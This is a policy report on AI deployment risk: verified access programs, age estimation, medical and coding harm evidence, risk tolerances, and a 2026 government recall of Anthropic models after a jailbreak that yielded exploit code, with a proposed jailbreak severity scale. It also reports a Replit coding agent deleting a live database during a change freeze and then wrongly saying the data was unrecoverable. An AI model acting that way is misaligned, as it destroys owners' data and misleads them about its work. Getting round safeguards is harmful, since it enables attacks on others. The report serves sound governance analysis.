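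To guard against stolen access, the Cyber Verification Program requires members to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. A stolen key therefore works for a week at most, but that is still long enough to misuse a model that has written a working attack overnight. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require a form of login that a fake web page can't capture. Members of the higher tiers must also run background checks on their staff and use devices the organisation controls.

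### Checking age in consumer chatbots

Developers rarely vet the users of consumer chatbots, but they do try to identify children. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signs such as the times of day an account is active and the age its owner has given. Accounts that seem to belong to under-18s get stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual role-play. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

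The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors, 12 of them would get the adult version at that error rate. If the system also mistook 5% of the 900 adults for minors, 45 adults would get the restricted version along with 88 minors, so about a third of the people it restricted would be adults. OpenAI could miss fewer teenagers by treating more borderline users as minors, but it would then ask more adults for their documents.

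Those documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had attacked one of its suppliers and might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Estimating age from behaviour avoids most of this risk but makes more mistakes. Neither method detects a fifteen-year-old using a parent's account.

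Anthropic sets its minimum age at 18 and closes accounts when it confirms that the user is younger. This removes the need for a teenage version of Claude, but teenagers who want to keep their accounts have a reason to hide their age. For a fifteen-year-old who has had a miserable week, a model that responds carefully to signs of distress in users of any age may be better protection than an age check.

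### A customer that rejected the rules

Anthropic knew the identity of its customer, the US Department of Defense, which awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The two disagreed about what the department could do with Claude. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

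Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the law had not anticipated AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

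The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The label became official in early March, and Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

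OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce its limits by running the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's approach gives the developer a better chance of seeing how the customer uses the models, though the public can't check how well it works on classified systems.

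A developer can therefore hold to its usage policy against a powerful customer, but it may lose the contract, and the customer can take the work to a competitor. Anthropic's break with the US government was only partial, since by October the government was helping it review applicants for Specialized Access. Better verification would not have prevented the dispute, because both sides knew who the customer was and disagreed about which purposes were legitimate.

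## Can harms in medicine, coding, consumer chat and security be compared?

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a written rule to argue about, but developers have seldom said how much harm they would accept in a given use. The strictest-use rule and the first version of the weighted rule both depend on that limit. Both also require measuring harm to compare with the limit, in a unit that means the same thing in a clinic as in a bank.

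### What companies say about their tolerances

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each company on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and two more reviewed all the scores.

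All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The main gap is that no company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. xAI's framework, for example, sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it doesn't specify a probability, and a one in ten chance of those deaths is very different from one in a billion. No company described how it had arrived at a tolerance or set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

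These scores reflect what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. The researchers were at SaferAI, which had helped write one of the twelve frameworks. Some companies have changed their policies since the scoring, but in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The limits that the EU's code requires are also meant to be "clear and measurable", according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

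These frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, so a company could score 100% without stating a tolerance for a missed heart attack, an insecure payment page or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

### A company that scores risk by use

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, comes closest to a scale for different uses. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a model risk (MR) score that runs from 1 to 5:

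| Score | Intended use | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, "no intended industry" | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | Defence and security | A business unit leader approves a detailed assessment |
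| MR5 | None listed | An independent committee approves a detailed assessment |

NVIDIA also scores a model's capabilities and its autonomy, and uses the highest of the three scores. A system that recognises objects therefore gets a low score if it counts stock in a shop and a higher one if it tracks surgical instruments.

A general-purpose model scores 5 on capabilities because nobody has defined what it can do, so its uses don't affect the result. The developer could bring it down to MR4 by testing it in a well-defined setting and then technically restricting it to that setting. As with tiered access, the developer has to separate the uses before it can treat them differently. The scores determine who must approve a model, but they don't set a limit on how many wrong diagnoses an MR3 model may make.

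NVIDIA has a second score for individual hazards, which is meant to make different kinds of risk comparable:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, so the total lies between 1 and 64. The formula leaves out the number of people harmed, and even enormous differences in probability change the score by at most a factor of four. A very unlikely catastrophe, such as a pandemic, can't score more than 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it is permanent, instant, random and impossible to see coming. A chatbot that often freezes for a second could score 4 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 25 if the freezes are sudden and random, even though users notice them at once. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact numbers matter less than the comparison between risks, but in this example the formula ranks the risks in the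 wrong order.

### Medicine

Medicine has the best evidence, because researchers can give many people the same case and check their decisions against those of doctors. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. A fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

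When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without chatbots did better than these users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing the right action.

Much of the trouble came from how users and the model communicated. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

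All three models are now old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current products. The study design is still the right one for a release decision because it tests the model together with its users. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do. The comparison group also allows an estimate of marginal risk. The chatbots made no detectable difference to people's decisions about whether to seek care.

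Evaluations of newer products have mostly left out the human user. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough. *CARE-Bench* (2026) puts the figure at 51.6% and reports that the service was too cautious in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

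Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the first figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to versions of just four cases. The test also made the service answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. The researchers gave the original cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they answered a patient's message in ordinary prose. In every prose answer counted as an error, the model advised the patient to see someone the same day, which the graders treated as less than an emergency.

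The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that it is safe. But a threefold difference caused only by how testers ask for the answer is enough to reverse a release decision. Suppose the developer in the invented example had based its figure of 2 units of medical harm on a test with 50% under-triage. If harm fell in proportion, under-triage of 17% would give about 0.7 units, and the same model would pass because that is below the tolerance of 1.

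Other medical studies measure harm differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which doctors found unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of real patients' questions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 models and four clinical tools on 1,100 tasks based on consultations between family doctors and specialists. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test, so a model that says less can look cautious and still be dangerous.

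Using AI models as graders would make such studies cheaper, but they don't yet provide a fixed scale. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a measurement in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was about 0.04, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model was consistent with itself, however.

In one recent study, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic, while doctors watched each conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.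 The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 per thousand, so the study is far too small to show whether the chatbot meets a limit of one or two harms per thousand.

To estimate harm from any of these results, a developer needs to know what people ask. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. At that rate, 1,000 health conversations would include about 200 personal ones. If one in 100 of those is an emergency, the model under-triages 20% of emergencies, and half of the patients follow its advice, 0.2 people per 1,000 health conversations would delay urgent care. If only one in 1,000 personal conversations is an emergency, the figure falls to 0.02.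 The unknown share of emergencies therefore affects this estimate more than the dispute about test formats does.

### Consumer chat

Some of the same methods work for people in distress. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases, asking each to choose one of four urgency levels and rate its confidence. The chatbots rated an emergency too low 23 times, each time with high confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so a user could not have told the dangerous answers from the rest from their confidence.

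The Mount Sinai team found that ChatGPT Health showed alerts about a suicide helpline more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. A developer that only counted alerts might have concluded that the safeguard was working.

The best-known figures from real use come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people a week. It estimated that a similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These figures count people who may be vulnerable, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some would have been in the same distress without it, and some may have felt better after the conversation. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots, so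 a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which caused the other.

The evidence on minors has similar gaps. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 for a 2025 article in *JAMA Network Open*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found it helpful. But a fifteen-year-old might find an answer helpful because it removed the need to tell a parent. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility. A court can examine one death in detail, but its findings can't show how often chatbots contribute to such deaths or prevent them.

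Dependence also doesn't fit the invented example's unit, harm per thousand sessions, because it builds up over months and each conversation may be harmless. To measure it, a developer would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all.

### Coding

Coding should be easier, since anyone can run a program and see whether it works. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. The models introduced a security flaw in 45% of cases. Later that year CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found an average of about 10.8 problems per change written with AI and 6.5 per change written by people alone.

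Both companies profit from worries about bad code, and models have improved since. The larger problem is that a flaw in code may never cause harm, because a reviewer may remove it, the program may never be used, or nobody may attack it. Similarly, a wrong answer in a medical study may never injure a patient, but a programmer has more opportunities to catch the mistake.

Agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, because they act as well as write. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. The owner recovered it, so the lasting damage was small. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later affected a company that had not asked the agents to do anything.

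Such incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of comparable tasks that ended safely. Sessions are also a poor unit for measuring how often agents cause harm, since a session might be a question about one line of code or a night of unsupervised work with access to a company's servers.

### Security and biology

In security and biology, developers mostly measure what a model can do, or how much it helps a person, rather than how often people are harmed. For example, the count of 181 working attacks that Claude Mythos Preview wrote against Firefox measures the model's success in a laboratory rather than the number of victims.

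Uplift trials come closer to measuring harm because they involve people. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%. Carrying out such a plan also takes laboratory skills, which Active Site, a research organisation, tested in a trial it reported in 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

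The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and later models are much more capable. Still, the difference between the two results suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a score for written plans as a measure of danger. Neither trial could show how many people would attempt an attack. In cybersecurity, developers can count real cases, such as the 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, but only those they detect.

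### What stops a common scale

The evidence for each use stops at a different point on the way to actual harm:

| Use | What researchers mostly count | What they would still need to know | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Wrong advice in written cases | How often real users face such cases and follow the advice | The patient |
| Consumer chat | Poor replies to distress; signs of attachment | What would have happened without the chatbot | The user, who may be a child |
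| Coding | Flaws in code; single accidents | How many flaws survive review and cause damage | The programmer's employer and its customers |
| Security and biology | What a model can do or help a person do | How many people will try, and how many will succeed | People who may never have used the model |

More research could fill some of these gaps. A hospital that recorded 100,000 consultations would know its error rate quite precisely. Rare disasters can outweigh every ordinary harm in the weighted rule, but their rates are harder to measure. To show from experience that a disaster happens less than once in a million sessions, a developer needs about three million sessions without one. A popular chatbot reaches that number within hours, but only after release, and its record can't show what a more capable model would do.

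The last column of the table raises a problem that more measurement would not solve. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Science* that people apply different standards to risks they choose and risks others impose on them. He compared deaths per hour of exposure from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, with those from involuntary ones, such as electric power. He concluded that the public accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also estimated that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

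Starr inferred what people accept from what they already live with, which assumes that they know the risks and have real alternatives. Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, using a list of 30 activities and technologies. Their respondents also wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, as well as for unfamiliar and uncontrollable ones. These features often occur together, so it is hard to say how much of Starr's factor of 1,000 comes from consent alone.

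In the invented example, the factor would mean that if programmers accept 2 units of harm to themselves per thousand sessions, outsiders would accept 0.002. The benefit of security work is four times that of coding, so the cube rule would raise the outsiders' limit 64-fold, to about 0.13. Even the verified professionals, at 4 units, would be about 30 times over that limit. Few people would want a rule that stopped banks from testing their own defences, so Starr's figures can't serve as a formula for AI. His distinction still matters, because a unit of harm to a consenting programmer and a unit to a stranger should not count equally against the same limit.

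Breaking down harm by use doesn't separate people who knowingly accepted a risk from those who didn't. An insecure payment page harms both the programmer who accepted the risk and the shoppers who did not. Patients choose to ask a chatbot, but hardly any know its error rate. A developer could report two figures for each use, one for harm to informed users and one for harm to everyone else, and set a separate limit for each.

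### Limits on probability and severity

A numerical limit would set how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. Koessler and colleagues want such limits to inform decisions but not settle them automatically, at least until risk estimates improve.

One way to use such a limit is to translate it into something a developer can test. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that each has a one in a million chance of success, and that an unprotected model would raise this to one in 100,000. The expected number of successful attacks would rise by

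1,000 × (0.00001 − 0.000001) = 0.009 a year

If society accepts a rise of no more than 0.0001, the safeguards may let through at most 1.1% of the model's dangerous help. Outside testers could check this requirement, and Stelling and colleagues could not find one like it in any framework. But if there are 100 attackers instead of 1,000, the safeguards could let through up to 11%. Anyone can dispute the number of attackers used to set the limit, but the correct number has to come from other evidence.

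### Structured expert estimates

Where there are no records, developers have to ask experts for estimates. In a structured process, the experts usually make their estimates separately, see one another's reasons and then revise. Sometimes the organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who answer them well.

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell back to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

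The rise of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which could be compared with deaths from bad medical advice, but the two figures aren't equally reliable. The part of the experts' forecast that can be checked was badly wrong, since most of them expected AI to reach that level on the virology test after 2030 and a model did so in 2025. The estimate also concerns AI in general, so it doesn't show how much one more release would add.

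When experts estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying estimates for each step, their errors multiply too. If they overestimate each of five steps by a factor of two, the final estimate is 32 times too high. A developer should therefore publish the full range of estimates and check whether its decision would change from the low end to the high end. If it would, the developer can't claim that the experts' estimates settle the decision.

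### Safety cases

Google already requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe enough, before a general release. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments for advanced AI: the model can't do the dangerous thing, the safeguards would stop it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first two concern misuse, and the third concerns a model acting against its developer's wishes.

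Safety cases suit a general-purpose model because each use can have its own evidence. The case for a health service could rest on a trial with patients, and the case for public access to a coding model could rest on months of attempted jailbreaks. Nobody has to convert a missed diagnosis and a stolen database into the same unit. Each case still needs a risk limit, because "safe enough" means nothing without one. Somebody also has to read the cases together to judge the overall risk.

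After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government required operators of offshore installations to produce safety cases. The Royal Air Force also had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that because the Nimrod had flown for decades, the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed serious dangers. An AI developer with a finished model and a launch date is under similar pressure to assume that the model is safe. It could guard against this by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and publishing that argument with the safety case.

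## Should developers or governments set the limits?

Until 2026, developers almost always read the safety cases for their own models and decided whether the risk was acceptable. In June of that year, the US government overruled a developer's release decision for the first time, after the two had applied different limits to the same model.

### The order, the launch and the recall

Government vetting began as a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process for checking advanced models, including classified tests of their hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up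 to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order ruled out using any of this to create compulsory licensing.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, after testing Fable's safeguards with the government. The company says officials explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

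Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the matter reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, but the government acted against only one company.

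At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it.

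Lutnick had written a limit on who could have access to the two models, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone, so the limit worked as a worldwide recall.

Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted a classifier. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised the government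 earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Two views of the same jailbreak

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its marginal risk, which it estimated to be close to zero. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, among them GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

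Many outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose, and said almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

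The government gave several reasons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, emphasized the jailbreak in a public post. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said it broke through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks considered any way around Mythos's safeguards serious because Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government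 to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that the company had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

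Anthropic measured the harm in the answers that the jailbreak had produced. Sacks worried that the same method might produce more harmful ones, and running the same prompts through Kimi can't rule that out. But there was little evidence for this. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests that are probably harmless and that it blocks as a precaution. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter didn't explain what use a foreign military could make of the models.

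They also disagreed about how much leakage to tolerate. An unnamed official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know, and had said so at the launch. But if the possibility of a jailbreak is enough to rule out a release, the acceptable leak rate is zero, which no current safeguard achieves. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

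The invented example shows how strict a zero limit is. With tiers, the highest acceptable leak rate was 9.5%, or 2.9% if leaked requests were three times as harmful as average. If they were ten times as harmful, at 240 units per thousand sessions, the limit would be 2/237, or about 0.8%. A regulator who expects leaks to be very harmful should demand a very low rate, but can justify zero only by ignoring the benefits or assuming that a single leak could cause unlimited harm.

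The new classifier in Anthropic's fix also interrupted more harmless programming. If it wrongly rerouted another 1% of coding sessions in the example, and each lost 40% of its benefit, programmers would lose 24 units of benefit per million sessions. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, the fix prevented hardly any harm, and programmers benefited mainly from the model's return.

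### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates each jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor first scores how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If it adds nothing, the jailbreak gets level 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds scores for the other three criteria: breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. A technique that is already public gets full marks for discovery, and one that took months of specialist work and remains secret gets none. The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

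Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon found would stop at the first step and get level 0. An official who disagreed would have to name something the jailbreak made possible that other tools did not, or argue that the scale understated the risk. That would have been a better argument than the one in June, because outsiders could have repeated the tests.

The scale has the usual weakness of marginal risk, because a jailbreak's level falls as rival models improve. Adding up the scores can also put a mild, widely known jailbreak on the same level as one that is hard to find but gives experts a lot of help. The draft does not settle the level at which a government should be able to recall a model. Anthropic proposes to start deploying fixes immediately in the worst cases, but a company can't decide how much risk a government should tolerate.

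### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved each customer's access individually. There were about 20 customers, and OpenAI did not name them.

OpenAI had found that Sol did not reach the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so its policy would have allowed a general release with safeguards. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release.

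The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. OpenAI began the public release on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. It later chose to hold GPT-6 Astra back for twice as long, so the length of the delay was not the main problem.

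The main problem was that outsiders could not tell why some customers got access and others did not. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Choosing customers individually has the same drawbacks whether a government or Anthropic does it, but an applicant rejected by only one AI company can at least go to another.

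Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would make money if it approved OpenAI's models quickly and Anthropic's slowly. Even if officials ignored this incentive, competitors would have reason to doubt their impartiality as long as the approval criteria were secret.

The permanent process is not much more open. Officials presented the voluntary framework to leading companies at the White House on 4 August but do not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a source familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved"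 models from the companies that attended the briefing.

The framework would reportedly require a company to keep a model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access while the government reviews it. Rules about release usually omit such requirements. A limit that started on release day would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What a delay buys when others catch up

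Withholding a model prevents harm only until attackers can get something as good. In 2026 that took a few months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. By late June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, while producing about a third as much text. Sol was still weaker in at least one respect, since it did not complete a full attack on Chrome or Firefox without human help in OpenAI's tests. By the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could take over a computer through its browser. On this evidence, OpenAI was three to five months behind Anthropic in cybersecurity.

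It is harder to tell how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average, but that average covers many abilities, and the gap in hacking may differ. Kimi K2.7's success shows that an open model had matched what Amazon's jailbreak produced, which is far less than matching Mythos.

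The value of a lead of this length depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they have 1,000 serious flaws to repair and fix 100 a month, a three-month lead leaves 700 when attackers get an equivalent model, and a six-month lead leaves 400. If they could fix 200 a month, a three-month lead would also leave 400. Paying for faster repairs can therefore substitute for a longer delay, without keeping the model from programmers and patients.

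The June controls did badly by this standard because they took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, while attackers kept every other model they had been using.

A better argument for withholding a model is that a rival can train on its answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing, so releasing it may shorten the rival's lag. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would have given it the chance to do this. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The argument is weaker for Fable than for Mythos because Fable passes dangerous security questions to an older model, so a rival would learn little about hacking from the answers.

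The US government cannot recall weights that Moonshot AI has already published. The August framework also appears to exclude open-weight models, so officials would most carefully review the models that developers can still withdraw. One argument for excluding open models is that they arrive later, after people have seen what closed models can do and defenders have had some time to prepare. This argument holds only if the lag is longer than the time defenders need.

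### The legal tests on offer

Two state laws leave the release decision to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's abilities pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the law, which includes breaking its own framework. But no official can stop a release, and a company that sets a loose limit and keeps to it complies with the law.

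The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the largest developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee the companies. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

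Three proposals in Congress would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

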